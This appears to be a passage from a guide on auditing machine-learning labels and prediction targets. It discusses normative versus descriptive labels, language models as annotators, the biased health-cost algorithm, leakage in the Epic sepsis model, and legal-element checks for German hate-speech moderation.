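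### Which label should count as correct

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system built to automate human judgements should reproduce the judgements people actually make, so the normative label is arguably the correct one. The University of Toronto, where several of the researchers worked, goes further in its summary of the study, concluding that descriptive labels "overstate the ubiquity of norm violation". That conclusion assumes the normative labels give the true rate.

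People who judge violations may be considering a rule's purpose, not just being kind. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that both a rule's text and its purpose influence whether people and language models judge that someone has broken it. A labeller who decides that a plate of vegetables with one small fritter doesn't violate the lunch policy may have understood what the policy is for. But knowing the purpose can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptive-with-context labellers knew it too and still reported more violations.

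One objection to normative labels is that they build the labellers' leniency into the system. If a kitchen bans nuts because a pupil has a severe allergy, it is an error to approve a dish that might contain them. Labellers may also be readier to excuse some people than others. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that bias against protected groups does not appear to explain their results, since the gaps were largest for meals and dogs. But normative labels could still be biased when the items are people or their speech. In their preliminary analysis of comments, the choice of labels changed the predicted violation rate by 13.5% for comments that mention men and 14.6% for those that mention women. They recommend collecting normative labels under conditions designed to limit bias, and accept that this costs much more than using existing data.

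Another argument for descriptive labels is that other people can check them. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of image moderation in which three AI models record facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting. A written formula then turns these facts into a verdict under a particular policy. If a picture's verdict differs between policies, anyone can find the clause responsible.

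One of their formulas shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Their nudity policy for general social media allows medical and educational content, but the formula permits exposed nipples only in artistic, cultural or sporting contexts. It would therefore label a breast cancer photograph like the one Instagram removed as a violation, even if all the recorded facts were right. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading one line, which they couldn't do if a labeller had given a verdict without explaining it. But the mistake affects every such photograph, and a person who knew the policy's purpose might never have made it.

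The kind of norm should determine which labels to use. If a rule can be stated in measurable terms, its owner should state it that way, for example by replacing "large" with a weight, and collect descriptive labels. If the norm is a standard, such as "respectful", reviewers need normative labels from people competent to apply it. A normative label from an online worker is only weak evidence of whether something violates the norm.

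### What disagreement between labellers means

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses similar names for a different distinction. In its *descriptive paradigm*, labellers give their own opinions, which a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. In its *prescriptive paradigm*, labellers put their opinions aside and apply the one view set out in the dataset creators' guidelines, as a platform needs them to do when it enforces its content policy.

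Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a short definition. Agreement was 73.9% for personal opinions, 93.7% with the detailed guidelines and 72.5% with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

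Judging by the control group, people who receive a one-line rule seem to fill the gaps with their own views, so normative labels may record personal opinions even when the question mentions a rule. High agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either, because 20 people can consistently apply guidelines that leave out an exception.

Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive, since neither asks whether a post violates a policy. This is debatable for the prescriptive paradigm. Deciding whether a post meets a platform's detailed criteria for banned speech is very close to deciding whether it breaks the platform's rule. The four kinds of question still need separate names in an audit, because disagreement has a different meaning in each:

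| Type of label | Example question | Likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion (Röttger's descriptive paradigm) | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Different beliefs, or carelessness |
| Guideline label (Röttger's prescriptive paradigm) | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Labellers misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines are unclear |
| Descriptive label (Balagopalan) | Does this comment use obscene language? | The feature is vague or hard to see |
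| Normative label (Balagopalan) | Does this comment violate the forum's guidelines? | The case is hard under the rule, or labellers differ in how ready they are to find a violation |

A single agreement figure can hide disagreement on the cases that matter most. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation policy. Two of the researchers judged every post independently and reached a kappa of 0.81. Later, two of them chose the better decision on posts that two AI models had labelled differently, and their kappa was only 0.27. The later task offered more possible answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the many easy posts had raised the overall score.

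### Language models as labellers

Many teams now use language models instead of human labellers. No published study appears to have repeated the Balagopalan experiment with models, but several recent results are relevant to whether models would show the same gap.

The closest parallel is *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). They gave six language models 500 exchanges between users and AI assistants, and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each model judged every rule separately and then again as part of the full list. The violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always fell when the model saw the whole list. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for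 a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues asked about violations in both conditions, so this is not a replication, but the pattern is similar in one respect. When a model had to judge each rule before giving its overall verdict, the verdict almost always followed from those judgments. The gap arose because the models judged the individual rules differently, much as Balagopalan's labellers saw fewer of the individual features. Liao and colleagues regard the leniency as a danger, since a rule meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

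Models are sometimes stricter than people when they label violations and sometimes more lenient. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three people and two model judges decided whether AI responses followed a documented cultural norm. The people accepted 59% of the responses and the models about 49%, and the models were stricter in about 86% of the disagreements, though the check covered only 65 responses. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), people and a model checked whether project proposals met their stated constraints, and the model was more lenient. Over 486 checks, the people marked 12.6% as unmet and the model 5.3%. A team that replaces its labellers with a model therefore has to measure whether the model is stricter or more lenient on its own task.

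Results also depend on how much of the rule a model is given. In the Bluesky study, models that received only short descriptions of the banned categories flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding each category's detailed scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that explicit classification rules improved models' agreement with human labels more than any other part of a prompt, although the gain was only about 0.03 on its agreement measure.

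Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter a model's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which was not significant. The largest shifts exceed any difference Balagopalan and colleagues found between factual and normative labels. A tester who asks a model a factual question and then a normative one can't attribute the difference in its answers to the rule without trying several wordings of each.

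### The relabelling check

An evaluator can find out what kind of labels a dataset contains, and how far they depart from the rule, in five steps:

1. Obtain the labelling prompt. This includes the instructions, definitions, examples and screen layout, and the method that turned several answers into one label. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose these as a matter of course. If nobody can produce them, the evaluator should record the type of label as unknown.
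2. Draw a sample. The evaluator should sample items labelled as violations separately from the rest, because violations are often rare.
3. Relabel the sample under the rule. People competent to apply the norm should see the full text with its exceptions, but not the old labels. A second group, assigned at random, should answer the original question again in a similar layout, to show how many labels change when the question stays the same.
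4. Measure the shift in both directions. Violations that become acceptable can cancel out acceptable items that become violations, so the overall rate may hardly move even though many labels are wrong.
5. Report disagreement. The report should say how the labellers divided on each item and give results for disputed cases separately. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, scores language models on disputed and undisputed decisions in this way.

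Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments with descriptive labels, of which 2,000 count as violations. An evaluator samples 100 of the violations and 100 of the acceptable comments. Five trained moderators apply the forum's full rule to each comment, and the majority decides. Another five answer the original factual questions.

| | Under the rule | Original questions again |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that became acceptable | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
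| Acceptable comments that became violations | 4 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Estimated labels changed in the whole dataset | 600 + 320 = 920 | 240 + 160 = 400 |
| Estimated violations in the whole dataset | 1,720 | 1,920 |

Under the rule, 34 of the 200 sampled labels (17%) changed. This overstates the share for the whole dataset, because violations make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the dataset. The corrected figure, which is needed to bound a classifier's error against the norm, is about 9.2% of labels departing from the moderators' judgement. About 4% of the labels would have changed without any mention of the rule. The fairest estimate of the rule's effect on the violation rate comes from comparing the two new groups, and shows a fall from 19.2% to 17.2%.

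The estimate of 320 missed violations is based on only four comments. The true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%, or between 80 and 800 comments, so the evaluator should relabel more of the comments marked acceptable before relying on the estimate. Suppose the moderators split three to two on 18 of the 34 changed comments. One changed vote would have reversed each of those results, so the evaluator should report them as disputed.

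Balagopalan and colleagues say the simplest remedy for users is a test set of normative labels from the system's own setting. They also suggest further training on such labels. Before doing either, the evaluator should read the 30 comments that the moderators cleared. If most of them quote an insult to object to it, the original labels left out an exception and the developers should correct those labels. If the moderators cleared the comments because they thought the insults were mild, whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide whether it permits mild insults.

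## Checking whether the predicted quantity is the one that matters

Many models learn to predict institutional records rather than labels made for the purpose. Insurers record what they paid, hospitals record what staff ordered, and courts record who was arrested again. A reviewer usually can't relabel these records the way moderators can relabel comments, but can check whether the people with the highest predictions are the ones the norm is meant to reach.

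### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examine a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients who need care most. The algorithm is therefore supposed to rank patients by health need.

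The algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost, using the previous year's insurance claims but not the patient's race. Cost seems a reasonable choice because sicker people generally need more treatment, insurers record costs precisely, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

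Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm's score was roughly *calibrated* across Black and White patients for cost, the quantity it was built to predict. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

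The score was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other obstacles to care, including transport, work commitments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

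A score is calibrated for cost across race if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average cost. The norm requires them to have the same average health need. Suppose that each condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in White patients and $1,600 in Black patients. Making the cost forecast more accurate can't correct the resulting difference in health need, because even a perfect forecast would give the same score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, who would each cost $8,000 a year.

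Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, explains that a target can also match the intended quantity on average across the population while being too low for Black patients and too high for White ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this source of bias differs from others researchers have described and is harder to detect. The developers of the health-cost algorithm, for example, had left out race, and comparing predicted with actual costs would have reassured them. Autor gives an example from education, where exam results and college admissions mostly reflect the wealth of a school's families, and parents who choose schools by these measures widen the difference between schools.

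### Replacing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much the selection would change if Black and White patients had to be equally ill to qualify. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be exchanged were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. We shouldn't expect a real algorithm to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' recorded health from the year the algorithm was meant to forecast.

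A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way but on different targets. For the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, the table gives their share of each total and the proportion who were Black.

| Prediction target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
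| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness and about a quarter less of the spending. Even a health system that mainly wants to save money has a reason to reconsider total cost as the target, because the programmes work mostly by preventing crises that lead to expensive emergency care. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for more of those costs.

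The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the data and training process the same but used a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness, because a condition is usually recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show the effect using a US health survey that tested participants' blood for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. A model trained only on the diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though its inputs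 included race and ethnicity. If doctors at the hospital also missed more chronic conditions in Black patients, the real gap in illness at equal scores was wider than one condition.

Sometimes no better target is available. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a proposal to keep predicting cost but use only measures of current health as inputs. Among equally ill patients, past spending and demographic details reflect access to care more than need, so leaving them out can bring the prediction closer to need.

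A reviewer can examine other prediction targets in four steps:

1. Find out how an event enters the record and who has to act first. A medical cost appears only if a patient seeks care and someone provides it.
2. Obtain a measure closer to the norm, at least for a sample. It should not depend on the same actions, as a blood test given to everyone does not depend on visits to a doctor.
3. Compare groups on that measure at equal scores, particularly near the threshold for action.
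4. Train the same model on other plausible targets and see which people enter or leave the selected group.

### Sepsis alerts that follow clinicians' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it, so that clinicians notice patients they would otherwise have treated later. Evaluators, however, usually measure whether patients the software scores as high-risk go on to meet the formal criteria for sepsis.

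A model can predict sepsis by picking up what clinicians do. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture or start antibiotics, and the order appears in the patient's record. A model that raises its score in response will often be right, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

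In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's medical records software. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest score in each stay. They then repeated the calculation using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and again using only those that also came before the first sign of treatment, which they defined as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

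The table includes the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the criteria for sepsis were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores that also came before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

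An alert in the last row had a precision of 5%, so it was hardly more informative than choosing a patient at random. The middle row is closer to how researchers usually test such models, but it is less strict than it looks. It excludes every score after the onset of sepsis, yet in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

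The figure of 0.87 is also higher because patients with sepsis stayed in hospital longer. Their median stay was 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so they had many more chances to receive a high score.

These results don't prove that the model was copying clinicians. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information about each patient, which can reduce accuracy by itself. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that the team suspects some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion. An order is an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors request lactate tests for other reasons too. An alert might also hasten treatment even after someone has ordered a culture. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different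 workflows and reported better patient outcomes. Outcome studies are the right kind of evidence for that claim because they measure whether the alerts helped.

The first version of the model may have had a problem with its target as well as its inputs. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment and care patients received. A model trained on that definition learns to predict which patients clinicians will treat for sepsis, and it can't learn from patients whose sepsis everyone missed.

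Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that each hospital trains it on local data, using an international consensus definition of sepsis. The model's inputs still include medicines given and procedures carried out, so it could learn from clinicians' reactions.

The new version's reported accuracy is much higher. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also reports low precision, a heavy alert burden and large differences between institutions, and recommends that each hospital test the model locally. These tests should include the cut-off that Kamran and colleagues used. The first version's AUROC fell by 0.40 between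 the most generous and the strictest calculation, so an AUROC of 0.9 can't show how early or useful the warnings are unless the evaluator states which scores were included.

Results for the first version also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports earlier AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83. Differences between hospitals probably account for some of this variation. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for the reasons in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals.

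### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with patients' health because the hospital had recorded both. Coston proposes a test for when nobody has recorded the intended quantity. It checks for *discriminant validity*, which requires that a model not measure what it isn't supposed to. The tester chooses one or more *permissible proxies*, acceptable stand-ins for the intended quantity, and an *impermissible proxy*, such as race. The model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

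Coston applies the test to a model for law school admissions. The model uses an applicant's admission test score and undergraduate grades to predict whether his or her first-year law school grades will be above the median. The data come from the Law School Admission Council. Half were for training the model, a quarter for calibrating it and a quarter for the test, which works as follows:

1. Choose the outcomes. The permissible proxies for success are first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxy is gender, and Coston repeats the test with race, recorded as white or non-white.
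2. Assume that the model fails. The null hypothesis is that it predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones.
3. Convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, using the calibration data. This reveals information about race even if nobody designed the score to express it.
4. Calculate how far each probability was from what happened to each person. Rank the four errors from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest.
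5. Average the impermissible proxy's rank over everyone. If the four outcomes were interchangeable, the average would be about 2.5.
6. Shuffle the four errors at random within each person, many times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. If this is rare enough, reject the null hypothesis. The model passes.

The admissions model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained with a technique meant to remove racial information also failed. Without the calibration in step 3, both versions would have passed.

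Coston uses calibration partly to stop the comparison from depending on how common each outcome is, but calibration doesn't fully remove that dependence. In these data 93% of people are white, while about half have above-median grades. After calibration, a score that contained no information about anyone would give everyone a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades. Its error would be smaller for race than for grades for every white person, or 93% of the total. The 91% in Coston's result is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts race. The AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender.

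An uninformative score can pass for the same reason if nearly everyone has the permissible outcome and only half have the impermissible one. Testers should therefore run such a score through the procedure and see whether it passes.

Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. She also tested COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. COMPAS did not pass the test for either age under 25 or race. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 after a correction for running two tests. A slightly lower value would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than race. The test can't show whether re-arrest, which also reflects policing, is a good permissible proxy.

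The health-cost algorithm would probably have passed this test with cost as the permissible proxy and race as the impermissible one. The score predicted cost well but was a weak predictor of race, since Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th. The harm arose because the same score meant different things for patients of different races, which this test doesn't examine.

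### Comparing a model with existing practice

A developer can reply that every recorded target is imperfect, and that what matters is whether the model does better than the current way of choosing. Obermeyer and colleagues provide figures for this comparison. The hospital's programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and they simulated other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all chronic conditions |
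|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The reply is partly convincing. Selecting patients by predicted cost would have reached more illness than actual enrolment did, although slightly fewer of the patients would have been Black. But beating existing practice is too low a standard when the developer could have used a better target. As the last row shows, selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions, using the same data, would have reached about 60% more illness than selecting them by predicted cost.

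The doctors in this comparison had also seen the algorithm's scores, and practical rules, such as excluding nursing home residents, limited whom they could enrol. To learn what the algorithm adds, a health system would need to know whom doctors choose without it. For sepsis alerts, it would need to know how many patients the software identifies before clinicians do, which Kamran and colleagues' strictest calculation approximates.

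### Whether a prediction should settle the decision

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to more than poor targets. They use *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about those people based on the predictions. They examined eight examples, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and medical risk, and argue as follows:

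1. Institutions justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. An accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, and extra tutoring won't change that.
3. The recorded target differs from what the institution cares about, so accuracy on the target overstates accuracy on the goal.
4. The systems have further weaknesses. Conditions change after training, many social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people can't easily challenge decisions, and some learn to game the score.
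5. These problems come from the method itself, so redesigning a particular system will not remove them.
6. Such systems should therefore be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

The main answer is that an institution can separate prediction from decision, estimating risks as accurately as possible and then deciding openly what to do about them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who do not reply to Wang and colleagues by name, illustrate this with free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. In their invented city, Black residents live farther from the court, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 additional appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produces 710. The model can't determine whether a more equal distribution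 is worth 20 more missed hearings. In a survey of 144 people, only 19% chose the option with the most appearances.

Separation handles disputes about thresholds and competing aims well, but it doesn't correct a bad target. A committee that carefully debates how many patients to enrol will still favour the wrong ones if its list ranks them by cost. Separation also leaves the second step of the argument largely unaddressed. The court ride example assumes that everyone who receives a ride will attend. In practice, the institution would have to find out how much a ride helps each kind of person, which a forecast of who will miss court can't show.

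The fifth step is too strong. Changing what the health-cost algorithm predicted removed 84% of the measured gap without replacing the rest of the system. But that improvement is measured by illness, and nobody has shown that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its problems unsolved or cause other serious harm. They also expect less justification when little is at stake, as with travel advertisements.

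One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. If a care-management programme has more eligible patients than places, comparing those who won a place with those who did not would also provide the missing evidence of how much the programme helps and which patients it helps most.

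## Auditing content moderation against law and policy

The breast cancer post that Instagram removed in October 2020 shows what an auditor of a moderation system should look for. The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* describes a pink image, posted for an awareness campaign held every October, with eight photographs of symptoms and descriptions in Portuguese. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook's automated systems failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image.

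### A missed exception

The system had checked for nudity, an element of the rule in Facebook's Community Standards, which also apply on Instagram. It had not checked the post's purpose, which determines whether the exception applies. Facebook agreed that the removal was a mistake and restored the post in December, after the Board had taken the case. It then asked the Board to drop the case, and argued that the Board should consider only the outcome and not whether software had made the decision.

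The Board refused and found procedural faults that would have mattered even if the post had broken the rules. Instagram's guidelines allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness or explain that Facebook's standards took precedence. The notice to the user cited only the Instagram guidelines. Facebook did not tell users when software had removed their posts, and it had said publicly that people would not review every appeal. This user did appeal, but Facebook noticed its mistake only when the Board raised it. Facebook restored the post after the October campaign had ended.

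The Board recommended that Facebook let users appeal to a human reviewer, tell them when software makes a decision, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals. It also asked Facebook to publish how many automated removals its reviewers reverse.

Meta, then called Facebook, improved Instagram's detector in July 2021 to better recognise from text that a post concerns breast cancer, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). In one 30-day period in February and March 2023, the change helped send to human review an additional 2,500 pieces of content that Instagram would previously have removed. That is more than 80 a day, so mistakes like the removal of the post from Brazil were not rare.

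The figure is a count of reviews, however, and reviewers can still wrongly remove a post. To find out whether Instagram now respects the exception, an auditor would need to know how many of the 2,500 items the reviewers left up. The auditor would also need to sample the posts the system still removes without review and check how many the exception covers. Purpose-built test cases, like those in the HateCheck suite for hate speech detectors, can reveal some missing exceptions before users encounter them.

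### The elements of a criminal offence

A post can be hateful and still be lawful. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, divides its first variant into three elements, and a post has to meet all of them:

- Attack: the post incites hatred, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
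- Protected target: the attack is on a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, on a section of the population, or on a person because he or she belongs to one of these.
- Public peace: the manner of the post is suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace.

One social media post calls "German potatoes" a degenerate subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. "Potato" is derogatory slang for ethnic Germans. The post meets the first element because it calls for violence. It meets the second because Germans are a national group and a section of the population, making up about 90% of the country's residents. Relying on a legal commentary, Von Cossel concludes that the third element is missing, so the post is not an offence under this provision. On this reading, a post can disturb the public peace only if its targets are vulnerable and face a realistic threat of exclusion,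 and the majority population does not meet that condition.

A classifier is correct to label the post "hateful", but a system is wrong to report it as a crime under section 130(1). Von Cossel describes the post as a contested boundary case, and a court might read the third element differently. A test set should therefore name the element the verdict depends on. The verdict also does not settle whether a platform may remove the post under its own rules against dehumanising language.

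### Making a model check each element

Von Cossel used this structure to test whether language models can tell illegal posts from merely offensive ones. The test set contains 1,000 German posts from court decisions, web searches and an earlier research collection, along with some invented examples. Two paid annotators without legal training answered 15 yes/no questions about each post, and a formula turned their answers into a verdict. The reference labels are therefore descriptive, not normative. Six language models then judged the posts by three methods:

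- Short prompt: the model says whether the post is punishable under section 130(1), with no further guidance.
- Long prompt: the model also receives the statute, definitions of the elements and an explanation of how they combine. It reasons through them in order, but nothing forces its final answer to agree with its findings.
- Rulemapping: software asks the model a separate yes/no question about each element, with a short summary of the relevant case law and commentary. The software then calculates the verdict from the answers.

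A legal researcher who did not specialise in section 130 built the Rulemapping questions in about three hours, then spent another four to five hours refining them on about 50 other posts. The table gives precision and recall for the 868 posts on which the two annotators agreed.

| Model | Rulemapping | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
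| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

With either prompt, most of the posts that each model flagged were lawful. With Rulemapping, at least 80% of the posts that the three best models flagged were unlawful, and these models still found more than 80% of the unlawful posts. The long prompt contained the same kind of legal information, so that information alone can't explain the improvement. It must come from asking the questions separately, from calculating the verdict, or from both.

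Von Cossel suggests that models flag too much because they learned in training to recognise offensive language in general. In another German dataset, posts labelled toxic outnumber those labelled illegal by about nine to one. Most of the prompted models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes merely because a post mentioned it. The task concerned only section 130(1), and Holocaust denial is covered by section 130(3).

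Rulemapping worked poorly with the other three models. DeepSeek V3 still flagged slightly more lawful posts than unlawful ones, OSS 120B missed half of the unlawful posts, and GPT-5 mini missed 86%. Because an offence requires every element, one wrong "no" clears an unlawful post. If a model wrongly denied each of three elements in 5% of real offences, and these mistakes were independent, it would miss about 14% of them. An auditor should therefore measure errors on each element separately.

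The reference labels limit what the main result can show about the law. Lay annotators produced them, and excluding the 132 posts on which they disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases. A legal expert also labelled 102 posts and found nine unlawful. GPT-4o with Rulemapping caught eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five lawful posts. With the long prompt, it caught all nine but wrongly flagged 22 lawful posts. Rulemapping's advantage in precision also appears against expert labels, but with only nine unlawful posts, a single post changes recall by 11 percentage points.

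Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and ran the experiments on a proprietary commercial version of the method. Every verdict is published, so others can check the scores, but an independent team should repeat the study and include newer models. All six models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may benefit less from the method.

A study of defamation reports smaller benefits from separate questions. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested language models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of which had labels marking them as criminally relevant under sections 185 to 187. The labels come from a scheme of up to six yes/no decisions:

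1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group with a right to honour?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it an opinion or a factual claim?
4. If it is an opinion, is it an abusive insult intended only to defame?
5. Does it contribute to a discussion of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend the victim?

Asking these questions separately gave the best average results across four open models. But the strongest of the four, Gemma-4 26B, did better on average with all six steps in one prompt. Its best version had a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.740. Even in their best versions, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts, and most of the posts they flagged were not criminally relevant. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can help human reviewers decide what to look at first but should not moderate on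 their own. The two studies used different offences, posts, models and legal materials, so we can't tell from them why separate questions helped so much more in one than in the other.

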